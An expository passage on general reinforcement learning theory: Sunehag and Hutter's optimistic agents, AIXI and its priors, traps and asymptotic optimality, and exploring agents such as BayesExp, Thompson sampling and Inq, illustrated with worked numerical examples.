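# Peter Sunehag's optimism principle and the safety critiques of exploring agents

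## General learning agents and irreversible mistakes

Peter Sunehag, an artificial intelligence researcher, and Marcus Hutter developed a theory of optimistic learning agents at the Australian National University between 2011 and 2015. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) combines their conference papers into one long article. Sunehag had moved to Google DeepMind in London by the time it appeared. An optimistic agent in this theory acts on the most favourable hypothesis about its surroundings that it still considers possible, which pushes it towards things it has not yet tried.

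An agent must try things to learn, but some of its actions can't be undone. In later papers, Jan Leike, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter examined the harm exploration can do when some mistakes are permanent, and Cohen and Hutter eventually reversed the optimistic rule to get a pessimistic agent. The agents in all this work are idealised mathematical definitions, mostly with no limit on computing power, and the results about them are theorems.

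### Histories, environments and values

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a robot's history is all the data it has ever received and sent out.

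An environment, or world-model, is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for every possible history. A policy already contains all the learning the agent will ever do, since its response after ten steps can be completely different from its response after a million. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know, and $\nu$ for any candidate environment.

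Most reinforcement learning research uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation (the "state") and the latest action. The theory of general agents drops that restriction, so an environment may change its behaviour at step one million or react to something the agent did at step three.

To compare policies one needs a single number for how well each of them does. Adding up all future rewards will not work, because the sum may be infinite, so the theory multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that the discounts have a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, counted from the present history, is

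$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t} \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, and $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy could reach from the same history. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. At any step, a reward of 1 forever has value 1 and a reward of 0 forever has value 0. Without the division, every value would shrink to zero over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this would make statements about the long run trivial. Sunehag and Hutter use geometric discounting that restarts at the present step, and multiplying their values by $1-\gamma$ gives the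 ones used here.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. With the common geometric choice $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the first 460 or so steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. Leike calls such a span the effective horizon.

### The Bayesian agent and AIXI

If the agent knew $\mu$, it could in principle compute the best policy and follow it. Since it does not, the standard proposal is to spread belief over many environments. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, takes a finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that includes the true one, gives each a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, and forms the mixture

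$$\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu .$$

The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, changing each environment's weight in proportion to the probability that environment gave to what the agent observed. Suppose two environments start with equal weight, and one gave an event probability 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2. If the event occurs, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If an environment gave the event probability zero, its weight drops to zero permanently.

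What makes the mixture convenient is that value is linear in it. The value of a policy in $\xi$ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, with the current weights:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) .$$

The Bayesian agent follows the policy for which this average is highest.

AIXI is Hutter's name for the Bayesian agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe, as well as those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. It gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Any prior that gives all these environments positive weight is called universal.

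The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because a change of machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, and a predictor built on the universal prior then makes at most a constant number of additional errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such theorem can hold for AIXI and that an unlucky choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically. This is because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad prior may steer it away from the action that would have corrected that prior. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data soon correct a bad prior.

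AIXI is optimal only in a qualified sense. It maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as unbeatable on that average but not the best agent in each individual environment. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes a rival for deviating.

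No one can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm, on the grounds that a computer could only approach its choices in the limit. Leike later proved that a computer can't do even that for exact AIXI, although it can for versions that fall short of the optimum by any fixed small amount.

### Exploration, ergodic environments and traps

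An agent exploits what it knows when it takes the action it currently rates highest, and explores when it takes another action to find out what happens. The two conflict even in a choice between two slot machines, one that has paid well so far and one that has hardly been tried, because every pull on the second gives up a pull on the first. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior will explore when, under that prior, the information is worth the reward it gives up. AIXI chooses actions this way, but it can stop exploring too early.

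A bad pull on a slot machine wastes only that pull. Much of the theory gets a similar guarantee for larger problems by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues remark that in such an environment there is "no such thing as real danger". They call an environment ergodic if some suitable policy leads back. Leike reserves the term for the stricter case in which every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and calls the looser case "weakly communicating". The looser condition is the one that matters for traps, because an agent that has gone wrong needs only one way back.

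Ergodicity makes mistakes reversible, but recovery may take a long time. If an agent has a horizon of 460 steps and needs 2,000 steps to recover, it loses nearly all of its future reward, as discounted from the time of the mistake. Leike's theorem on recovery therefore needs a condition on the discounting as well as on the environment.

General environments may contain traps, parts with poor prospects from which the agent cannot return. The standard example comes from Hutter, who discussed it in his 2005 book and in earlier papers. It has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and two environments, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. In $\mu_1$, taking $\alpha$ first leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and taking $\beta$ first leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. In $\mu_2$ the two are swapped. The agent chooses only once, before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

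One can measure the damage as regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for that environment, followed from the start, minus the agent's expected reward, both over $m$ steps. An agent that opens with $\alpha$ has regret $m$ in $\mu_1$ and 0 in $\mu_2$, and one that opens with $\beta$ has regret 0 in $\mu_1$ and $m$ in $\mu_2$. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected regret of $m/2$ in both, and no other randomisation has a better worst case. More intelligence or computing time would not help, because the agent has no information about which environment it is in when it makes the choice. Sunehag and Hutter accept without reservation that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general reinforcement learning.

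The example also shows why the success of universal prediction does not carry over to action. A predictor's losses have a bound that depends only on the complexity of the true environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, acknowledges that no useful bound of this kind exists for agents and gives heaven and hell as one of two illustrations. Both environments are about as simple as an environment can be, yet in one of them the agent still loses all future reward.

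### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

If no agent can guarantee a good outcome, theorists need a weaker standard. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter had already considered counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. The bad first move in the heaven and hell example would then count as a single error, however much reward it lost, which Hutter thought was in a sense fairer.

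The definitions that the field settled on work in a similar spirit. They come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1, when $\pi$ itself acts in $\nu$ and so produces the history. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish. Write $d_k$ for the gap at step $k$, that is, the best value attainable from the history $h_{<k}$ minus the value of $\pi$ from there. The condition is then

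$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_t}{t} \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

again with probability 1 in every $\nu$.

A slot machine with two arms shows the difference between the weak and strong conditions. The good arm always pays 1 and the bad arm always pays 0. Consider a policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It pulls the bad arm ten times in the first thousand steps, and the share of such pulls goes to zero over time, so the policy meets the weak condition in this environment. It fails the strong condition because, under geometric discounting, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimal value at each of these infinitely many steps.

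Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, and that whether a weakly optimal agent exists depends on the discounting. Leike stresses that the impossibility result does not apply to agents that randomise, and Cohen and colleagues cite one, Inq, that is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

In both definitions the best value, $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$, depends on the present history, so the agent is compared only with the best it can still achieve, and value lost through earlier actions doesn't count. If the agent in heaven and hell picks the wrong action, the gap between the best value and its own is 1 at step 1. From step 2 onwards both values are 0, so the gap is 0 forever. The agent therefore satisfies strong asymptotic optimality in that environment, as does every other policy, even though its regret grows by one at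 each step. Cohen and colleagues say that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Sunehag and Hutter give the same warning about a related type of guarantee, which limits the number of steps at which an agent acts badly. If an agent can destroy itself, doing so ensures that it acts optimally from then on.

Measuring an agent against the best policy from its present history is an odd benchmark, but it does measure something about learning. Every agent fails in heaven and hell when measured against the best policy from the start, so that test cannot rank them. An agent that passes the test from its present history does not keep overlooking a better course that is still open to it, though the test gives no credit for avoiding traps.

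### The button case

A small example helps compare the agents. At every step, the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing, so an agent that always plays safe has value 0.5. It can also press a button that it has never pressed before. In environment A, pressing the button once brings a reward of 1 forever. In environment B, pressing it once is a trap, bringing a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by pressing the button.

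The Bayesian agent computes a weighted average. If A has weight 0.9, pressing is worth $0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.9$, which is more than 0.5, so the agent presses. If A has weight 0.1, pressing is worth only 0.1, so the agent does not press.

These two agents differ little if their weights come from program lengths. Suppose A and B are the only possibilities. If the program for A is three bits shorter than the program for B, A has odds of eight to one, or a weight of about 0.89. If it is three bits longer, A has a weight of about 0.11. Changing the universal Turing machine can easily shift the lengths by that much, which would make an agent that would have pressed refuse instead.

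An agent that presses also learns after one step which environment it is in, though in B it can no longer use that knowledge. If the agent refuses, it receives 0.5, as it would in either environment, so its weights do not change and it faces the same calculation at the next step.

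## Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent

Optimism leads an agent to press a button it would otherwise keep refusing. An optimistic agent keeps a set of environments that it still considers possible and acts as if it were in the one with the highest expected reward, instead of averaging over them. Researchers had already used this idea to make agents explore in Markov decision processes. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, extended it to environments of any kind, restricting only the size of the class of environments and not assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

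Write $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the set of environments still in play at step $t$. The optimistic agent follows

$$\pi^\circ \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) .$$

The optimistic agent finds the combination of policy and environment with the highest value, then acts according to that policy. It differs from the Bayesian agent only in taking a maximum over environments instead of a weighted average, so it doesn't use the prior weights.

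### The algorithm for a finite class

The simplest version assumes finitely many deterministic environments, each of which fixes the next observation and reward. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for that environment. If an observation contradicts it, the agent picks again from the environments that still fit the history.

Suppose the agent faces two levers, each of which pays the same amount every time, and has four hypotheses about them.

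| Environment | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If Y is the true environment, the agent starts with W, which predicts a reward of 0.9 from the left lever, and pulls that lever. It receives 0.3, which eliminates W and Z. X now predicts the highest reward, 0.8 from the right lever. The agent pulls it, receives 0.5 and drops X. Only Y is left, so the agent pulls the right lever from then on.

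Now suppose Z is true. W and Z tie at 0.9, and the agent breaks the tie by taking the one listed first. It pulls the left lever forever, receiving 0.9 each time. The agent never finds out that W is wrong about the right lever, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

This is the main idea of the proof. Let $\nu^*$ be a hypothesis that the agent acts on and that no observation ever contradicts, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Then

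$$V_\mu^{\pi^\circ} = V_{\nu^*}^{\pi^\circ} = \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t}\max_\pi V_\nu^\pi \;\ge\; \max_\pi V_\mu^\pi .$$

The first equality holds because $\nu^*$ correctly predicts everything the agent will receive. The second holds because the agent chose $\nu^*$ as the environment with the highest best value in the set. The inequality holds because $\mu$ is also in the set, so its best value cannot exceed the maximum. The agent therefore does at least as well in $\mu$ as the best policy, which means it is acting optimally. If some untried lever gave more than 0.9, the best value in $\mu$ would have exceeded W, and the agent would have tried that lever.

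The argument also requires $\nu^*$ to stay at the top of the ranking as time passes, which geometric discounting ensures. All the surviving environments predict the same rewards up to now, so any environment with a higher value than $\nu^*$ later on would already have had a higher value at the start.

### Accepting both sides of a bet

It may seem irrational to act on the most favourable hypothesis rather than the most likely one. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, had themselves given an argument for the Bayesian agent, in terms of bets. A bet lists a gain or loss for each possible outcome of an uncertain event, and the agent must accept or reject it. In the version they published in 2015, strict rationality has four requirements:

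1. The agent finds every bet acceptable or rejectable, or both.
2. It finds a bet acceptable exactly when it finds the opposite side rejectable.
3. If it accepts two bets, it also accepts any positive multiples of them added together.
4. It accepts a bet that is certain to make money, and does not reject it.

An agent that meets these conditions must act as if it had a single probability distribution over the outcomes. It accepts every bet with a positive expected gain under that distribution and rejects every bet with a negative one. In the proof, each bet is a point in space, and a plane through the origin separates the acceptable bets from the rejectable ones. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the probabilities. A policy is also a kind of bet on which history will occur, so a strictly rational agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward under one prior. AIXI is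 an agent of this form.

Sunehag and Hutter then loosen the symmetry condition. An optimist that rejects a bet must still accept the opposite side, but it may accept both sides. The remaining conditions now apply to rejection, so the agent rejects sure losses and any positive combination of bets it rejects. These conditions yield a set of probability distributions. The agent accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive under at least one of them, and when choosing among several bets, it takes the one with the highest expected gain under any distribution in the set.

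Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The optimist accepts a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because its expected gain is 0.2 if the chance is 0.6. The optimist also accepts the opposite bet, because it has the same expected gain if the chance is 0.4.

The traditional objection is that someone could exploit such an agent. It would accept both a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails and a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1.2 on heads, and together they lose 0.2 however the coin lands. Sunehag and Hutter answer that their agent makes decisions one after another and doesn't hold several bets at once, so it is not necessarily open to this trick. They also point out that an agent may see a bet's outcome only if it takes the bet. It then learns about the world only by accepting, and what it learns early can bring higher earnings later.

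Sunehag and Hutter also have a practical reason. The strict axioms suit an agent that can plan for its entire life, because its plan would include the later benefits of information. Real agents can't plan that far. With a discount of 0.99999, the effective horizon is about 100,000 steps, far too many to simulate at every decision. An agent that will play a thousand games but plans only one at a time has no reason to accept a small loss in the first game to find a better strategy for the rest.

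The argument concerns a long series of bets and assumes that an agent that loses one can still profit from the next. The axioms don't include that assumption. They also don't favour optimism, since Sunehag and Hutter briefly note that swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting gives an equally good set of axioms for rational pessimism. A pessimist accepts a bet only if it looks good under every distribution in the set, so it would turn down both sides of the even bet on the coin. Economists had mostly used sets of distributions in this cautious way, and Cohen and Hutter's later pessimistic agent takes the same approach.

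Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, read this work as justifying optimism for exploration and showing that maximising expected utility can be strictly worse. That reading is fair to the work as a whole, but the axioms only permit optimism, and the case for preferring it comes from what the agent learns.

### A walk along a line

An example from Sunehag and Hutter shows the benefit of optimism. The agent starts in the leftmost of six states in a row. At each step it moves left or right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0, and the next four give −1 each. The rightmost state gives +1 in one environment, the "good line", and −1 in the other, the "bad line". The agent can learn which line it is on only by going to the rightmost state.

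Let the discount be 0.9 and give the two lines equal weight. The figures here are plain discounted sums, not scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the good line, the agent pays for four steps and then collects +1 forever:

$$-(1+0.9+0.81+0.729)+\frac{0.9^4}{1-0.9} = -3.439+6.561 \approx +3.12 .$$

On the bad line, it finds −1 at the far end, turns round and walks home. That makes nine steps at −1 before it is back at 0:

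$$-\frac{1-0.9^9}{1-0.9} \approx -6.13 .$$

The Bayesian agent values the walk at the average of the two, $\tfrac12(3.12)-\tfrac12(6.13)\approx-1.50$. Staying put is worth 0, so it stays. It learns nothing by staying, so it never moves, and on the good line it remains 3.12 below what it could still get at every step. It would walk if it gave the good line a weight above about 0.66, or, at equal weights, if the discount were above about 0.93.

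The optimistic agent walks because +3.12 is greater than 0. If the line is bad, it loses 6.13 once and then stays at home, which is now the right choice.

Changing its prior can also make a Bayesian agent walk. Sunehag and Hutter add a third environment in which the far end gives a very high reward. Even if this environment has only one per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, a reward above about 23 per step is enough to make the agent explore, though that reward may not exist.

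Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, apply the optimistic rule to priors instead of single environments. AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, so they give the agent several priors, such as one for each machine that seems natural, and have it act on the one with the highest expected reward. They present this as a partial remedy for AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too soon, and it also makes the choice of machine less arbitrary. With one prior, their convergence theorem requires its expected reward to eventually be at least as high as the agent could actually achieve. With several, at least one must meet this condition at each late step, and every prior must assign the true environment nonzero probability.

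### What the theorems guarantee

Sunehag and Hutter prove that the optimistic agent eventually acts optimally when given a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one. After some step $T$, its value equals the best attainable from the history it has reached. A finite class allows only finitely many contradictions, and after the last one the argument about uncontradicted hypotheses applies. The theorem doesn't specify $T$, which may be very large if two environments behave alike for a long time.

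A companion theorem, with the same assumptions, counts the mistakes. Call a step an error if the agent's value there is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable. With $N$ environments, the number of errors is at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma} .$$

Errors can happen only shortly before a contradiction. If the agent's hypothesis correctly predicts the next $\ell$ steps, the agent receives the predicted rewards over those steps, and because of discounting, all later rewards are worth at most $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$. The proof chooses $\ell$ so that this bound equals $\varepsilon$. Each contradiction can then account for at most $\ell$ errors, and there are at most $N-1$ contradictions because nothing contradicts the true environment.

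For 10 environments, a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives $9\times 4.605/0.1$, or at most about 414 suboptimal steps. Values here are again plain sums, which can reach 10, so an error of 0.1 is one per cent of the range. The bound is often loose. On the bad line the optimist makes five wrong moves, while the formula gives about 46 for a class of two environments. The bound also limits only the number of errors, not when they occur or how bad each one is.

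An environment that involves chance may never strictly contradict the data, so the agent for this case uses a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. It drops an environment once the probability of the whole history under that environment is at most $z$ times the highest probability under any environment still in the set. If $z$ is 0.01 and each observation is half as probable under one environment as under the leading one, the agent drops that environment after seven observations, since $1/2^7$ is less than 0.01.

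For a finite class of $N$ environments that includes the true one, Sunehag and Hutter prove that, with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, the agent comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value and stays there. Otherwise, the agent may discard the true environment through bad luck. With 10 environments and $z=0.01$, the bound is 0.91. A smaller $z$ raises the bound, but the agent then takes longer to discard false environments. The environments that survive need to agree with the true one only about what happens under the agent's own policy, so they may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take.

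A bound that grows with the number of environments is of little use when there are many of them. With 20 features, each fixed at 0 or 1, there are over a million possible environments, and the formula above allows about 48 million errors. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by building environments out of "laws", partial rules that each predict some of the features. In this example, 40 laws are enough, one for each value of each feature, and a single observation that contradicts a law eliminates every environment that contains it. At most 20 laws can turn out false, so the bound falls to about 920.

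The results also extend to some infinite classes. Finitely many environments can approximate a compact class to any chosen accuracy, so the agent can work with those. For a countable class, the agent starts with a few environments and adds more over time, but adds none while its current ones predict different results for its chosen action. If it adds deterministic environments slowly enough, its share of errors goes to zero, which is weak asymptotic optimality. Sunehag and Hutter could not prove this for countable classes that involve chance, because a new environment may start a period of conflicting predictions of unknown length.

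### Why not explore for its own sake?

An agent can also achieve bounds of this kind without optimism. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) presents Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), an agent that separates exploring from exploiting. MERL looks for the policy on which two of its remaining environments differ the most. If the difference is large enough, it follows that policy for a fixed number of steps to find out which environment is wrong. Otherwise it exploits. For a finite class of environments, its number of errors is close to the lowest any agent can guarantee.

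Two years later, Sunehag and Hutter called exploring to reduce uncertainty irrational. Suppose one option's return lies in [0, 0.3] and another's in [0.7, 0.8]. An agent that explores to reduce uncertainty will test the first option because its return is more uncertain. An optimistic agent never tests it, because its best case is worse than the second option's worst case. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with exploration phases, is irrational by their standard for the same reason.

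Sunehag and Hutter defend choosing an option with a return in [0.2, 0.85] over two others, one of which has a return in [0.7, 0.8]. If every value in each interval is equally likely, the first option averages 0.525 and the [0.7, 0.8] option averages 0.75, so an agent that maximises expected reward would reject the first. The optimistic agent chooses it because its maximum possible return, 0.85, is the highest of the three.

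The criticism of MERL is persuasive where wasted tests do a lot of harm, but MERL has the stronger theorem. For stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove a similar bound for an optimistic agent only when the discount is zero, meaning that only the next reward counts. They conjecture the bound for other discounts. The optimistic rule also ignores the lower end of the interval, so it would choose [0, 0.85] over [0.7, 0.8] even if the 0 stood for a trap.

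### When the agent cannot go back

After a wrong guess on the line, the agent can walk home, but it can't undo pressing the button. Pressing yields a reward of 1 forever in environment A, and the safe action yields 0.5, so the optimistic agent presses. It would do the same if A had a weight of one in a million, because the rule doesn't use weights. Adding a thousand more environments in which the button is a trap wouldn't change its choice either, because enlarging the set can't lower the maximum.

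If the true environment is B, the agent receives 0 and drops A. The press counts as its only error, because no policy can do better from then on. The agent therefore stays well within the theorem's bound, which allows dozens of errors, even though it loses 0.5 at every step forever. If the true environment were A and the agent never pressed the button, it would make an error at every step.

This is the weakness behind Sunehag and Hutter's warning about self-destruction. They consider the bounds directly meaningful only if the environment is safe, meaning that the best attainable value is the same after every possible history. In other environments, they also want the agent to act rationally, though they grant that even this can't prevent disaster. Their kind of rationality stops an agent from choosing self-destruction when some alternative has a higher value in every environment in its set.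 But it doesn't stop the optimistic agent from pressing the button, because pressing it is the best action in one of those environments.

They also sketch a more cautious agent. It would first be pessimistic, ruling out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment in its class, and then choose optimistically among the remaining actions. The paper describes this idea in a few sentences and doesn't give an algorithm or define disaster. The agent would behave sensibly in the examples here. It still explores the line, because walking along it is never a disaster. Pressing the button is a disaster in B, so the agent plays safe and receives 0.5 forever.

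Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that this caution has a drawback. The error bounds would then apply only to the actions the pessimist leaves, and the best action may be among those it removes, as in environment A. The filter also protects the agent only from disasters that some environment in its class predicts. In the heaven and hell example, it removes both actions, and the agent has to reconsider them.

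## Too little exploration and too much

Sunehag and Hutter turned to optimism because a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how severe this problem can be under an unlucky prior. Some agents explore enough to overcome any prior, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that in a dangerous environment such agents eventually destroy themselves or lose the ability to do so.

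### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however poor, and they call it the dogmatic prior. Take a policy $\pi$, such as always playing safe, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, so a universal prior can give it a large weight. The new mixture is

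$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment with a positive weight in $\xi$ still has one in $\xi'$, so the prior is still universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent assigns about 91 per cent of its belief to the imagined environment $\nu$ and 9 per cent to $\xi$. Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and considers leaving it. Leaving is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $0.909\times 0+0.091\times 1=0.091$ overall. Both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards if the agent stays with $\pi$. In the button case, $\xi$ predicts that the safe action will keep giving a reward of 0.5, so staying is worth 0.5 and the agent never presses the button.

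The agent also never gathers evidence against this belief. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes, and $\nu$ and $\xi$ differ only once the agent departs from $\pi$, so the odds are still ten to one after a million steps. The agent does become very good at predicting the results of its own policy, because $\xi$ adapts to the data and $\nu$ copies $\xi$.

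The theorem applies as long as the expected value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$. Below that level, the agent has little to lose by deviating from $\pi$ and may do so. The policy doesn't have to be cautious. Under a prior that is dogmatic about pressing the button, the agent expects a reward of 0 forever if it plays safe. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

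Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the universal Turing machine behind this prior is unnatural, but they don't have a rule that excludes it. An obvious rule would require that the machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but the dogmatic machine meets this requirement if $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ are simple. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, it needs only four extra bits to run the reference machine. The reference machine can simulate it with a program that describes $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which takes few bits when both are simple. The rule also doesn't specify which machine should be the reference.

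The construction relies on the threat of a trap, where the agent would receive a reward of 0 forever. Hutter had proved that the Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the agent's horizon grows without limit. Leike adds that the growing horizon is essential. If the horizon is bounded, a similar prior can keep the agent on a bad policy even in ergodic environments, because recovery takes longer than the agent looks ahead.

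### Intelligence scores and the case for optimism

The dogmatic prior also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to score a policy by its value in every computable environment, averaged with the weights of a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi ,$$

with all values counted from the start. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same prior as the measure. With a different prior, Leike and Hutter proved, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

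Changing the measure instead of AIXI has a similar effect. The measure can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. Since every policy is also Pareto optimal in this class, AIXI had no optimality property left that was both demanding and independent of the prior.

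Leike and Hutter say the problem can be reduced by adding an exploration component to AIXI or by optimism, for which they cite Sunehag and Hutter. Optimism would help because an agent that takes a maximum over separate environments ignores their weights, so giving one threatening environment 91 per cent of the belief makes no difference. Optimistic AIXI, which takes a maximum over several priors, gets the same protection only if the priors aren't all dogmatic about the same policy.

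### Agents that explore on purpose

After the other optimality criteria failed, Leike and Hutter were left with weak asymptotic optimality, which doesn't depend on the prior. Lattimore's agent BayesExp achieves it in all computable environments, as long as its horizon doesn't grow too fast. BayesExp normally maximises expected reward like any Bayesian agent. But when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it follows the policy it expects to change its beliefs the most for a whole effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

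This rule does not account for danger. Suppose BayesExp gives a weight of 0.001 to environment A, where pressing the button brings a reward of 1 forever, and 0.999 to environment B, where the button is a trap. Pressing would reveal which environment the agent is in, an expected information gain of about 0.011 bits. Playing safe teaches the agent nothing, so the expected gain from pressing stays the same, and the agent presses once the threshold drops below it, while still believing with 99.9 per cent probability that the button is a trap.

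Leike and Hutter themselves doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap and because BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They ended their paper by asking what a good criterion would be.

Thompson sampling instead explores by drawing an environment at random according to the current weights, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to zero. Its regret per step also goes to zero if the discounting is well behaved and the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, the loss from having acted badly before switching to the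 best policy shrinks to zero as time passes.

The button environment B isn't recoverable. A Thompson sampler with the same weights as above samples A about once in a thousand draws, and when it does, it presses the button. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues comment that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because there might be treasure inside.

### How Inq achieves strong optimality

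Leike and Hutter (2015) list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in a table of optimality criteria, but they consider only deterministic policies, for which Lattimore and Hutter had ruled it out. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, that attains it in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The earlier impossibility result does not apply to Inq because Inq chooses some of its actions at random.

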